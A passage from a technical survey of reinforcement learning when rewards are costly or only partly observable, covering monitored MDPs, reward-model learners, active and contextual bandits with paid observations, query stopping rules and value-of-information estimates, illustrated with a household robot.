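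A smaller example in the appendix isolates the error. An agent in the middle of three cells can stay put or end the episode by moving left or right. Suppose for illustration that moving left gives an environment reward of 1 and moving right gives a monitor reward of 1. Qᵉ and Qᵐ then sum to 1 for each move. Staying has a value of 0.99 in Qᵉ, calculated as if the agent moves left next, and 0.99 in Qᵐ, calculated as if it moves right next. These values sum to 1.98, so the agent stays forever and receives no reward.

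The sequential learner avoids this conflict by choosing the ordinary action from Qᵉ alone, and then the monitor action from Qᵐ. In Button, however, only an ordinary action can stop the monitor's penalties, and pressing the button is a wasted step according to Qᵉ, so the agent walks past it and keeps being penalized. Button is not what Parisi and colleagues call an invariant world, one where the best way of doing the task is still best once monitor rewards count too. They proved that the sequential learner finds the best policy in invariant worlds.

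### Filling the gap with an estimate

The fifth learner keeps a reward model, a table R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) with the average reward it has seen for each environment state and action. N(sᵉ, aᵉ) counts how often it has seen that reward. Whenever a reward r̂ᵉ is visible, the learner updates both:

N ← N + 1

R̂ ← [ (N − 1) R̂ + r̂ᵉ ] / N

If the agent has seen rewards of 2 and 1 for washing a plate, its reward estimate R̂ is 1.5, and a third reward of 3 moves it to (2 × 1.5 + 3)/3 = 2. The first observation replaces the table's initial value, because the weight on the old value, N − 1, is then 0.

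On every step, whether or not the reward was visible, the learner also updates its Q-values:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a include the monitor's state and action, but R̂ depends only on the environment's. If the household robot has spilled water once in front of its owner, R̂ for spilling is −10, and the update also uses −10 for a spill in an empty house. In Simple and Penalty, asking and not asking then differ only by the −0.2 in rᵐ, so the trained agent never asks. In Button, a single Q-table covers both kinds of reward, so the agent can weigh the detour to the button against the negative rᵐ it avoids.

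This learner observes rewards only because some of its random actions early in training happen to be requests. It never makes a request in order to learn. Those early observations are enough in nine cells. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Beyond Optimism* that a reward model cannot be accurate unless the agent explores in a way that reveals rewards.

### The same comparison with neural networks

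A table is impractical when there are many states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* used a ten-by-ten grid in which a robot waters eight plants that slowly dry out. Watering a dry or partly dry plant earns +1, watering a wet one −1 and watering the bare floor −0.2. Observing a reward carries a penalty of 0.2. This world has more than 10¹⁸ states, so one neural network predicted rewards and another estimated Q-values from those predictions.

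In ten training runs, the learner with a reward model again did best. It soon stopped asking for rewards and performed nearly as well as the best policy. The learners that recorded 0 or skipped updates did worse, but the paper describes the reverse of the earlier pattern, with the learner that recorded 0 asking all the time and the one that skipped updates asking only when watering.

The paper presents this as a replication and does not comment on the reversal. With ⊥ = 0, the condition for asking implies that requests should occur only when the robot waters a plant that needs it, which is close to what the paper reports for skipping. The two labels may have been swapped, or the networks may have changed the behaviour, since training on monitored steps also shifts a network's estimates for unmonitored ones. The result supports the reward model but is weak evidence about how the other two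 methods fail in larger worlds.

### When the reward model is certain to succeed

Parisi and colleagues proved that the tabular reward model converges to an optimal policy in any monitored MDP with finitely many states and actions that meets three conditions:

- The agent can get from any joint state of environment and monitor to any other, so no mistake shuts it out of part of the world for good.
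- For every environment state and action, there is some situation in which the agent can see the reward. A later section covers worlds that break this condition.
- The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

The learner must also keep trying every action in every state forever, but less and less often, so that in the long run it acts on what it has learned. Its learning rate must shrink slowly enough to correct early errors and fast enough for the estimates to settle.

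In the proof, endless exploration and the three conditions together ensure that the agent sees the reward for every environment state-action pair infinitely often, so the average R̂ approaches the true expected reward. Since a return is a sum of rewards, replacing each reward with its expected value leaves the expected return unchanged. The update therefore becomes ordinary Q-learning on the true rewards in the limit, and older results show that Q-learning converges.

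These conditions are sufficient, but Parisi and colleagues note that they may not all be necessary. For example, a monitor that adds certain kinds of bonus to the rewards isn't truthful but leaves the best policy unchanged.

### How much slower learning becomes

The theorem does not establish how fast the agent learns. To measure this, Parisi and colleagues compared the reward model with an oracle, a learner that incurs the same monitoring penalties but sees every reward, even those it does not ask to observe. Like the reward model, the oracle averaged its rewards in a table, so the comparison isolates the effect of missing observations.

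The comparison included three harder monitors. In N-Monitor, one of five monitors, chosen at random, is on at each step. Querying that monitor reveals the reward but carries a penalty of 0.2, while querying any other gives the agent a reward of 0.001. In Limited-Time, the monitor starts each episode on and at every step has a 20% chance of turning off for the rest of the episode. In Limited-Use, the monitor runs on a battery with seven charges, and the agent gets an extra reward of 1 if it reaches the goal with the battery empty. A second set of runs, up to 100,000 steps long, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every environment reward.

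The table gives the average number of steps before a learner settled on the best policy.

| World | Oracle, fixed rewards | Reward model, fixed rewards | Oracle, noisy rewards | Reward model, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 6,703 | 10,790 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 5,686 | 9,793 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | 5,640 | 11,312 |
| N-Monitor | 1,568 | 2,146 | 23,087 | 56,346 |
| Limited-Time | 1,911 | 2,109 | 26,977 | 58,790 |
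| Limited-Use | 2,157 | 2,252 | 20,197 | 47,342 |

With fixed rewards, observing each reward once is enough, and the reward model took 4% to 65% more steps than the oracle. With noisy rewards, it took 1.6 to 2.4 times as many steps as the oracle. It found the best policy in at least 97 of 100 runs in every setting. The sequential learner was faster in N-Monitor with fixed rewards, at 1,639 steps. With noisy rewards, neither two-table learner found the best policy in any run. This is probably because the experiment used a learning rate of 1, so each noisy reward overwrote the last one, while the reward model averaged them.

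With a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 0.05 can mislead the agent even when the goal is worth 1. If the model's reward estimate for a harmless step is +0.01 instead of 0, repeating that step forever appears to be worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as the goal. The agent therefore has to estimate many rewards of 0 to within about 0.01. Averaging noise of 0.05 down to that level takes about 25 observations of each reward, and an agent that sees only some of its rewards takes longer to collect them.

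*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* later gave the first bound on learning time in this setting, for a different algorithm. It bounds the number of steps the agent takes with a clearly inferior policy. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability that the monitor reveals a reward. It is therefore twenty times as high for a monitor that answers one request in twenty as for one that always answers. The paper also shows that, in the simpler case of bandits, this dependence on ρ is essentially the best any algorithm can achieve.

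### Asking before or after the outcome is known

In a monitored MDP, the agent decides whether to ask to see the reward when it chooses its ordinary action, before it knows how that action turned out. Parisi and colleagues do not discuss what happens if it asks afterwards, but this is easy to work out from their update rule.

Suppose an action earns +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin, so its expected reward is 0. If the agent decides before each toss whether to ask for the reward, about half the answers are +1 and half are −1, and R̂ settles at 0 however often it asks. If it instead watches the coin land and asks only after a win, the first answer sets R̂ to 1, the second leaves it at (1 × 1 + 1)/2 = 1, and so does every later answer. The update then records a reward of 1 for every toss, including the losses. If another action gave a certain reward of 0.5, the agent would keep tossing and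 earn 0.5 less per step on average. The effect is smaller when the selection is weaker. If the agent asks after 90% of wins and 10% of losses, R̂ settles at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The earlier formula for the bias of an observed average, Cov(q, r)/P(q), applies to each entry of the reward table separately. An agent that chooses its queries before seeing the outcomes can ask about plates constantly and about spills only occasionally. This biases the overall average of the rewards it has seen, but the covariance within each entry is zero, so both entries converge to the correct values. The reward model therefore remains accurate in the long run even if the agent queries mostly in favourable states, as long as it sometimes queries in the others. Its entries become biased if the agent queries selectively after favourable outcomes.

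The reward-model learner gains nothing by asking for evaluation only after wins, because each request carries a penalty of c and the learner's update does not reward it for raising R̂. The habit would have to come from another source, such as earlier training on observed return or an arrangement in which the robot calls its owner to inspect finished work. This problem is especially likely when whole episodes are evaluated, because by the end of an episode an agent usually has some idea of how it went.

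The simplest remedy is to make the agent commit to a query before it acts. If that is impractical, the designer can add the visible sign of success to the state, so that safely delivered plates and dropped plates have separate entries in the table. An agent that asks only about safe deliveries then leaves the entry for dropped plates empty. The designer can see this gap, but could not tell a biased average from an accurate one by looking at it. The exploration that the convergence theorem requires would also fill the empty entry.

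### Monitors that hide rewards by size

Asking in advance does not help if the monitor selects which rewards to show. The monitor function takes the actual reward as an input, so it can show the +1 from a coin toss and hide the −1.

The three conditions rule this out for fixed rewards but not for random ones. If an action always earns −1 and the monitor hides every −1, the agent can never see that action's reward, which violates the second condition. But suppose the reward depends on a coin toss and the monitor hides only the losing tosses. The monitor is truthful, because it never shows a false number, and the second condition holds, because the agent still sees rewards for the toss infinitely often. Yet R̂ settles at 1 instead of the true average, 0. The proof's error is the step from seeing a reward infinitely often to learning its average, which is valid only if the rewards shown are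 a fair sample.

No other algorithm could close this gap. Suppose a robot can carry its bucket half full, which always earns +1, or completely full. A full bucket earns +2 four times out of five and spills the fifth time. A spill always blinds the sensor briefly, so the robot receives ⊥ when it asks for the reward. If a spill is worth −10, the full bucket has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so half full is better. If a spill is worth −1, the expected reward is 1.4, so completely full is better. The robot's observations are the same in both cases, and both cases meet all three conditions, so no learner can be guaranteed to find the right policy in both. The theorem as stated is therefore too strong for random rewards.

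This gap does not affect the experiments, because none of their monitors depends on the size of the reward, even in the noisy versions. The monitor function in *Model-Based Exploration* also takes the actual reward as input, and the paper adds no condition on how the function uses it, so its guarantees appear to have the same gap.

The theorem would hold with a fourth condition, that whether the monitor shows a reward does not depend on how large the reward is, given the states and actions of the environment and monitor. Designers would have to check this condition because feedback often violates it unintentionally. For example, if an owner comments only when annoyed, the robot sees rewards only for bad outcomes, which would lead it to avoid work that is usually fine.

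If the condition fails, the learner can still work out how wrong its average might be. Let m be the average of the rewards it has seen for an action, h the share of its requests that came back as ⊥, and r_min and r_max the lowest and highest rewards possible. Then, given enough requests made in advance,

(1 − h) m + h r_min ≤ expected reward ≤ (1 − h) m + h r_max

For the full bucket, m is 2 and h is 0.2. If rewards can range from −10 to 2, the expected reward lies between −0.4 and 2. The half-full bucket's certain reward of +1 falls inside that range, so the robot cannot tell from its records which bucket to carry, although it would choose the full one if it relied only on the reward model.

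## How much a reward query is worth

A learner that maximises total return should query whenever the answer is worth more than c. But the value of an answer is hard to calculate even in a bandit, where the learner's only other decision is which option to take.

Suppose the household robot can wash plates by any of k methods. Each method gets a plate clean with a fixed probability that the robot does not know. A clean plate earns 1 and a dirty one earns 0. For each of T plates, the robot picks a method and decides whether to have its owner inspect the result, at a cost of c. Krueger and colleagues call this an active bandit and measure performance by regret:

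Regret = Σ [ μ* − μ(aₜ) + c qₜ ]

Here μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the method used on plate t, μ* is that of the best method, and qₜ is 1 if the robot queries and 0 otherwise. A robot that used the best method from the start and never queried would have no regret. With c = 2, one inspection cancels the reward from two clean plates, so it is worthwhile only if its result can improve thousands of later plates.

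### Asking for a while, then never again

If the robot does not query at one plate, it learns nothing, so it reaches the next with the same information and one fewer plate on which to use an answer. If a query was not worth c at the first plate, it is not worth c at the next. The best strategy is therefore to query for some number of steps and then stop for good.

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* for any rule that decides whether to query by a fixed function of past observations. Once the agent following such a rule doesn't query, its observations stop changing, so it never queries again. The agent therefore only has to decide when to stop querying.

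*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent with a fixed number of queries, B, and no price per query. It proves that any strategy for this agent can be replaced by one that makes all its queries in the first B steps and earns the same on average. The agent can postpone the steps it doesn't query because they never affect what it knows.

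These arguments assume that the options' averages stay fixed, that every step presents the same choice, and that the agent knows T.

### Why one query ahead is too short a view

Valuing a query by comparing the agent's best choice now with its best choice after one more answer often gives zero when the query's true value is large.

Suppose a robot knows that its usual method cleans 60% of plates. It has tried a new method four times and succeeded once. If it initially considered every success rate equally likely, it now estimates the new method's success rate at 1/3. One more success would raise the estimate to 3/7, or about 0.43, which is still below 0.6. No single answer can change the robot's choice, so the query has zero value when the calculation includes only that one query.

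There is still a 9% chance that the new method is better. Suppose 10,000 plates remain and c = 2. The robot could plan to ask about the new method up to five more times and give up at the first failure. It would ask 1.6 times on average, which would reduce its total reward by about 3.2, and it would lose another 0.3 or so by using a method that is probably worse. With probability 0.024 it would see five successes in a row, which would raise its estimate of the new method's success rate to 0.636. Switching would then gain about 364 over the remaining plates, so the plan has an expected gain of 8.7 and an expected loss of 3.5.

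Krueger and colleagues argue more generally that a single data point usually doesn't change which option looks best, so a greedy agent stops querying too early. The agent has to value whole sequences of queries. For rewards of 0 or 1, it could in principle do this exactly by working backwards from the last step, but the number of possible states of knowledge grows as T²ᵏ. With two options (k = 2) and 10,000 steps (T = 10,000), that is about 10¹⁶ states. The agent also cannot simplify the problem by scoring each option separately, because the choice between two options can depend on what it knows about a third. Practical rules therefore rely on approximations.

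### Why small differences are so expensive

Telling apart two options whose averages differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A difference of 0.1 takes about 100 observations, and a difference of 0.01 takes about 10,000.

In an ordinary bandit, where the agent observes every reward without penalty, two options with similar mean rewards are hard to tell apart, but choosing the worse one loses little. If the means differ by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² tries of the worse option to tell them apart, and each try loses Δ, so the total loss is about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. An agent that never tells them apart loses at most TΔ over T rounds. The worst gap is Δ = 1/√T, where these two losses are equal and the regret is of order T^(1/2).

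In an active bandit every look also costs c, however small the gap. The comparison now costs about c/Δ², and setting this equal to TΔ gives

Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), with regret of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3)

Over 10,000 steps, an agent that picks the wrong arm when the gap is 0.01 loses at most 100. Finding the better arm would take about 10,000 queries, for a total charge of 20,000 at c = 2, so the agent should just pick one. At this value of c, the worst gap is about 0.06, with a regret of around 585, compared with 100 for the ordinary bandit. If T grows a thousandfold, the ordinary bandit's regret grows about 32-fold and the active bandit's grows 100-fold.

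Krueger and colleagues took the exponent 2/3 from the theory of partial monitoring, which covers decisions with many kinds of incomplete feedback. That theory classifies problems by their worst-case regret as trivial (0), easy (T^(1/2)), hard (T^(2/3)) or hopeless (T). Ordinary bandits are easy, but active bandits are hard because the agent learns only from actions it knows to be at least c worse than the alternative.

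Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat c^(1/3) T^(2/3) by more than a constant factor on every problem. In their proof, one of k coins lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, the others are fair, and heads earns 1. After the agent sees n flips, the probability of any event in its behavior differs by at most ε√n from what it would be if every coin were fair. They set ε to (c/T)^(1/3).

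- If n is well below (T/c)^(2/3), then ε√n is small. The agent often fails to favour the biased coin and loses ε/2 on most flips, for a total of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3).
- If n is that large or larger, the queries alone cost cn, which is again of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The constant in the bound is about 0.1 when there are many options, but the bound is trivial when there are six or fewer. This restriction seems to be a limitation of the proof, since the rough argument above already works with two options.

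### Stopping when the difference is too small to matter

Tucker and colleagues turned the comparison between c/Δ² and TΔ into a stopping rule called Worth-it-Width. The agent keeps a confidence interval around each option's average, which shrinks as it sees more rewards. With high probability, 8 log(2kT/δ)/Δ² queries are enough to tell two options apart, where δ is the probability of error the designer accepts. Paying for them is not worthwhile if they cost more than TΔ, the loss from a wrong choice. This happens when Δ is below

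w = [ 8c log(2kT/δ) / T ]^(1/3)

The agent does not know Δ, so it uses an upper bound. Its fallback is the option whose interval has the highest lower end. It computes each option's possible advantage, which is the upper end of that option's interval minus the lower end of the fallback's. If no option other than the fallback has a possible advantage above w, the agent commits to the fallback and never queries again. Otherwise it takes the fallback or the option with the largest possible advantage, whichever it has observed less, and queries it.

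It matters that the agent takes whichever of the two options it has observed less. One test instead used UCB, a standard algorithm that always takes the option whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, and let it query until the intervals separated. UCB did about as badly as an agent that queries on every step. It rarely takes an option that looks worse, so that option's interval stays wide and the intervals never separate.

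The experiments use two options, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.5, which makes w about 0.26 at c = 2 and 0.77 at c = 50. At c = 50, the robot gives up on any difference smaller than 77 plates in a hundred. The rule's regret guarantee has the same dependence on c and T as the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, but it also grows in proportion to k.

### Fixing the number of queries in advance

Fixed-N, a second algorithm from the same paper, chooses its number of queries without using the rewards it observes. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm with queries for the first n steps and without them afterwards. The ordinary algorithm must have a regret of at most K√n over its first n steps, where K is a constant specific to the algorithm, not the number of options. Its average loss per step must also be no higher after the queries stop than before.

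Under these assumptions the average loss per step is at most K/√n throughout, so

total regret ≤ cn + TK/√n

More queries raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the number that makes the sum smallest:

n = (TK / 2c)^(2/3)

With K = 1 and T = 10,000, this is 2,500^(2/3), or about 184 queries, when c = 2 and 100^(2/3), or about 22 queries, when c = 50. The table shows the bound for several values of n.

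| Queries bought | Bound at c = 2 | Bound at c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,482 | 4,722 |
| 22 | 2,176 | 3,232 |
| 184 | 1,105 | 9,937 |
| 1,000 | 2,316 | 50,316 |

When the cost per query rises 25-fold, the agent makes about one-ninth as many queries, but its total query cost nearly triples. At the best n, query costs make up a third of the bound, and the loss from imperfect choices makes up the rest.

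Setting K = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but underestimates the number of queries, n. Tucker and colleagues used a constant well above 1 for UCB, and n grows as K^(2/3), so K = 27 would mean nine times as many queries.

Fixed-N matches the lower bound and works with many ordinary algorithms, but it makes the same number of reward queries whether the options' average rewards are far apart or almost equal. Tests with two options confirmed this, as its regret barely changed with the size of the gap.

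A third rule, Delta Max Regret, adapts to the answers. Let Φ be an upper limit on the agent's loss per step, given what it has seen so far. The agent queries if one more observation would lower the product of Φ and the number of steps left by at least c. The agent looks only one query ahead but avoids the problem described earlier, because an answer that leaves the robot's preferred method unchanged still narrows a confidence interval and so lowers Φ. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width in all the two-option tests at c = 1, and much better when the gap was small.

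### The cost of changing one's mind

Krueger and colleagues had earlier proposed a rule that asks how many queries it would take to overturn the current ranking. Their mind-changing cost heuristic estimates this number as

m = 2 [ (N + 1) Δ̂ ]², rounded up

where N is the number of times the agent has seen the reward of the runner-up and Δ̂ is how far the runner-up's estimated average lies behind the leader's. If several options trail the leader, the agent uses the smallest m. The square probably comes from the way luck accumulates: a run of random answers typically drifts by the square root of its length, so covering twice the distance takes four times as many answers.

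The agent then estimates its regret if it committed to the leader now, and queries only if

c m < α × (estimated regret of committing now)

where α is a constant that the designer sets. Suppose the robot has seen the runner-up nine times and puts it 0.3 behind. Then m is 2 × 3² = 18, and the queries needed to change its mind would cost 36 at c = 2 and 900 at c = 50. If committing now has an estimated regret of 200 and α is 1, the robot keeps asking at the lower price and stops at the higher one.

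Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on simulated options with rewards of 0 or 1, over 10,000 steps, at c = 2 and c = 50. They compared it with three other rules. The first, the knowledge gradient, uses an approximate model of the rewards to estimate the value of several queries in a row. The second queries with probability 1/t at step t, and the third stops querying once its underlying bandit algorithm has only one option left to consider. The heuristic never quite beat the best of the other rules at either value of c, but it was more reliable across the two. The second and third rules sometimes did badly because they don't take c into account.

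A further test at c = 2 compared the heuristic with a rule that stopped querying at a preset step, using six options whose averages ranged from 0.4 to 0.7. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret, and its results were much less sensitive to α than the other rule's were to the stopping step. This matters because a designer cannot tune the stopping step without already knowing how far apart the options are.

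Tucker and colleagues later found that the heuristic commits earlier than their own rules but picks the wrong option much more often. A wrong choice loses little reward when the gap is small or few steps remain, and the heuristic did better in those cases. Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer runs. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material* (2023), they also varied the cost per query, c. The heuristic did worse than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width up to c = 1 and better at higher costs, probably because those two rules rely on cautious confidence intervals, which take many reward observations to narrow.

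This weakness is worse in very short runs. On bandits of at most 40 steps, the newer rules did worse than random choice at their usual settings. Fixed-N and Delta Max Regret caught up only when the researchers set δ to values such as 50, which narrows the intervals but is not a valid probability. So the guarantees describe long runs well but are a poor guide when the agent can get only a few answers.

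### Observing other options, and budgets instead of prices

In an active bandit, the agent can see only the reward of the option it takes. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, let it pay to see the rewards of any number of options at each step, at c apiece, including ones it did not take. They also let the rewards change arbitrarily over time. Their algorithm has a worst-case regret of order

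(c k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(T ln k)

and they showed that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponents on c and T are the same as in the active bandit. Letting the agent look at an option without taking it therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, because the price of looking is enough to cause it. The second term takes over when c is close to zero and the agent can afford to see everything.

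An agent that faces arbitrarily changing rewards cannot safely stop querying them, because the best option may change after it stops. If each option's average reward is fixed, constant querying is wasteful. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives an algorithm that handles both cases without advance knowledge of which one applies. Over T rounds, its regret grows as T^(2/3) in the worst case, but only as log T if the averages are fixed and one option is clearly best.

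A cost per query has to be in the same units as the reward, and Efroni and colleagues point out that this is often unrealistic. Nobody knows how many good recommendations make up for annoying a user with a request for a rating. They therefore cap the number of queries at B and prove that the regret, excluding query costs, is at least of order T√(k/B) on some problems. If each query costs c, an agent that makes B queries has a total loss of about cB + T√(k/B). This is the Fixed-N bound with K = √k, so setting a cost per query amounts to choosing the budget.

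When every step presents the same choice, the agent can use each query as soon as it receives it. This can fail when the situation varies. Suppose the owner grants the robot a new query only when it is in the kitchen. A robot that uses each query at once learns only about kitchen work and keeps making mistakes in the bathroom. Efroni and colleagues proved that in a case like this the regret can be at least T/4, even though the agent gets a query on half of all steps. Their remedy, confidence-budget matching, queries only if the confidence interval for the current choice is wide compared with 1/√B. In a plain bandit with k options, this reserves an equal share of the budget for each option.

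### When each step brings a different situation

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, the context, before each choice. The argument for permanently stopping reward queries no longer applies, because the agent may skip a query in one context and meet a more informative context at the next step.

Tucker and colleagues tested this on records from Yahoo's front page, which had shown users articles at random. The context described the user and 20 available articles, and the reward depended on the chosen article. When each query deducted 0.01 or 0.1 from the reward, Delta Max Regret earned as much per step as a regression model that was fitted to all the data in advance and had no deductions. Fixed-N improved over time but made more queries than it needed. This is one of the few tests in this literature on data from real users, though the agent replayed old records instead of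 interacting with people.

Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, extended the theory to contexts described by d numbers, where each option's average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. As in the work of Seldin and colleagues, the agent can pay to observe any set of options. The worst-case regret is of order (ckd)^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from logarithms. If the weights stay fixed and every context has a clear best option, the regret grows only as log T or a power of it. In that case, observation costs on some problems must reach the order of

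c d k log(T) / Δ²

whereas in an ordinary bandit the corresponding loss shrinks to 1/Δ. The guarantees require the agent to know exactly how often each context occurs, which a deployed system would have to estimate.

### Asking where the ranking is in doubt

All the adaptive rules above stop querying once the agent knows which option is best, or that the remaining difference is too small to justify another query. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021) worked out how many queries are needed when the agent does not know how long the task will last, in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*. Such an agent cannot stop querying for good, because a small remaining chance of error loses more reward the longer the task continues. But if one option is strictly best, a number of queries proportional to log T is enough, so the agent queries less and less often.

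Some of those queries have to go to the best option. An ordinary bandit algorithm observes the reward every time it takes an option, so the standard theory doesn't need to count observations of the best one. Here the agent must use queries to learn both that the runner-up is no better than it looks and that the option that looks best is no worse than it looks.

If two options tie for best, the agent can never rule out a tiny difference between them, and a number of queries proportional to log T is no longer enough. The BuFALU algorithm of Merlis and colleagues handles this with a tolerance that shrinks over time. It queries only while the confidence intervals of the two leading options overlap and the possible gain exceeds the tolerance.

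In a simple simulation, one option always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. Over 100,000 steps, BuFALU made about 1/150 as many queries as the algorithms it was compared with, including confidence-budget matching. It took the worse option about four times as often, but did better overall at any query cost above 0.0025. When the researchers added a second option that always gave 1, BuFALU queried as much as the others, because the ranking of the two best options could not be settled.

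A learner that gains when its successes are seen responds to the rewards themselves. The table compares the two kinds of learner on pairs of options. It uses c = 0.5, 10,000 steps and rewards that vary by about 1 around their averages. The second learner records ⊥ as 0.

| Average rewards | Learner that maximises total return | Learner that records ⊥ as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4.99 | Soon stops asking and takes either | Asks on every step |
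| 5 and 1 | Asks about both until the order is clear, then takes the first without asking | Takes the first and asks on every step |
| −1 and −3 | Asks about both until the order is clear, then takes the first without asking | Stops asking and takes either |

The second learner loses the most on the last pair. Both options are bad, so querying either would record a low reward, yet choosing correctly between them is worth up to 20,000 over the task. In the second row, the two learners may behave almost identically until the order of the options is clear, because a learner that queries for information also queries the best option. A designer who checks only whether early queries go to high-reward actions could not tell the two learners apart.

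## Which steps are worth querying, and why common exploration rules never ask

In a bandit every step presents the same choice, so the agent only has to decide when to stop querying rewards. When a task has many steps, the agent also has to decide which steps to query, because some rewards could not change its plans, whatever their size.

### Rewards that every policy collects

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small worlds in which the agent knows where each action leads but doesn't know any of the rewards. In Late Fork, the agent walks down a corridor where each step allows only one action, then chooses between two actions at the end. In Early Fork, it makes its only choice at the start and then follows one of two corridors.

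In Late Fork, the agent should query only at the fork. Every policy collects the same corridor rewards, so they can't affect which policy is best, whether a corridor step earns 2 or 2,000. In Early Fork, every reward is worth querying, because the agent has to compare the totals of the two corridors. Once it has entered a corridor, it can't avoid the remaining steps there either, but their rewards help it choose a corridor in the next episode.

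Suppose the household robot washes four plates every evening, earning +2 for each, and then has to empty its bucket in either the garden (−1) or the bath (−3). Each query subtracts 0.5 from the robot's total reward.

| Step | Reward | Learner that maximises total return | Learner that records ⊥ as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four plates, no choice | +2 each | Never asks | Asks every evening |
| Bucket in the garden | −1 | Asks until the order is clear | Stops asking |
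| Bucket in the bath | −3 | Asks until the order is clear | Stops asking |

Once the first learner knows where to empty the bucket, it earns 8 − 1 = 7 per evening. The second records 4 × 1.5 = 6 every evening, wherever it empties the bucket, but actually earns 5 or 3. Late Fork distinguishes the two learners more clearly than a bandit does, because a learner that queries to gain information has no reason to query the plates even on the first evening.

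An unavoidable step can still be worth querying if its reward is related to that of a step the agent can avoid, because observing it may teach the agent about the avoidable step. Whether a step is unavoidable also depends on the available actions. If the robot could skip the washing-up, the plates would be worth asking about.

### Putting a number on an answer

Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing one reward, R(s, a), by comparing two policies. The ignorant policy π_ign is the best one given the agent's present beliefs. The informed policy π_inf is the best one if the agent also knows R(s, a). The value of information is the average difference between their returns:

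VOI = average over possible worlds M of [ V_M(π_inf) − V_M(π_ign) ]

Here V_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in world M, and the agent's beliefs determine how much weight each world gets. For a step that every policy takes, the two policies are the same and the value is 0. The number of times the agent queries a state-action pair is then

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c

where E is the number of episodes left and k sets how eager the agent is to ask.

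Suppose one action at the fork is known to earn 0.6, and the other earns either 0.2 or 0.9 with equal probability. The ignorant policy takes the first action and earns 0.6. The informed policy earns 0.6 in one case and 0.9 in the other, or 0.75 on average, so the answer is worth 0.15 per episode. With 1,000 episodes left, k = 1 and c = 2, we get N = 1,000 × 0.15/2 = 75.

That is far too many if one query reveals the reward. The formula implies that N × c = k × E × VOI, so with k = 1, making all N queries would use up the whole expected gain. The agent may stop sooner if it recalculates the value as answers come in. The formula also assumes that the agent learns the reward exactly, but a query may return only one noisy sample.

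The formula can also give too low a value because it considers one reward at a time, much like looking only one query ahead in a bandit. Suppose one corridor of Early Fork is known to earn 3.2 in total, and the other has five steps that each earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second corridor has an expected total of 2.5, and learning that one of its steps earns 1 would raise this only to 3. No single answer changes the choice, so the formula gives learning any one of the five rewards a value of 0. But the second corridor is better with probability 6/32, and knowing all five rewards would be worth about 0.18 per episode.

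Krueger and colleagues also tried an omniscient version, which compares an agent that knows every reward except the one in question with an agent that knows them all. By this measure, each of the five rewards in this example is worth 0.025 per episode, because the last unknown reward sometimes decides between the corridors.

Krueger and colleagues tested these rules over 4,096 episodes at c = 1 and c = 10, in worlds whose layout the agent knew. In "long-Y", a corridor that ends in a fork, the value-of-information rules did better than rules that query every state-action pair the same number of times, because they made no queries in the corridor. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they earned more reward but did worse overall because they queried more. The rule that beat them there queried every pair N times, choosing N by simulating the rest of the run in possible worlds.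 At c = 10, an agent that never queried also did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and its initial beliefs were optimistic. Krueger and colleagues caution against treating these results as a rigorous evaluation.

None of these rules accounts for the work an agent loses in getting to a step. If the robot has to stop working for an hour to reach the place where it can ask, the lost work counts against the query just as c does.

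### Why standard exploration does not ask

Well-tested exploration methods in reinforcement learning can fail when they are also used to decide when to query. *Beyond Optimism*, by Parisi and colleagues, shows this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts one cell from the left end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty.

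Suppose the left coin is worth 0.1, the right coin is worth 1 and is five steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9. The better plan is to walk right without pushing the button, which earns a discounted reward of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

Optimism means treating anything uncertain as if it were as good as it could be. It works well when rewards are visible. The agent estimates that both coins are worth 1, collects the nearer one, observes a reward of 0.1 and lowers its estimate for that coin. Next time it walks right and finds the large coin.

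With hidden rewards, the agent also starts with the left coin, but it receives ⊥, so its estimate for that coin stays at 1. Collecting the right coin appears to be worth 0.66. Pushing the button first appears to be worth less than either, because it only adds a penalty if both coins are assumed to be worth 1. The agent therefore collects the left coin in every episode.

More informative rewards in the empty cells don't solve the problem. In a version by Parisi and colleagues, each empty cell gives a visible negative reward that grows with distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still goes left, because the left coin ends the losses sooner.

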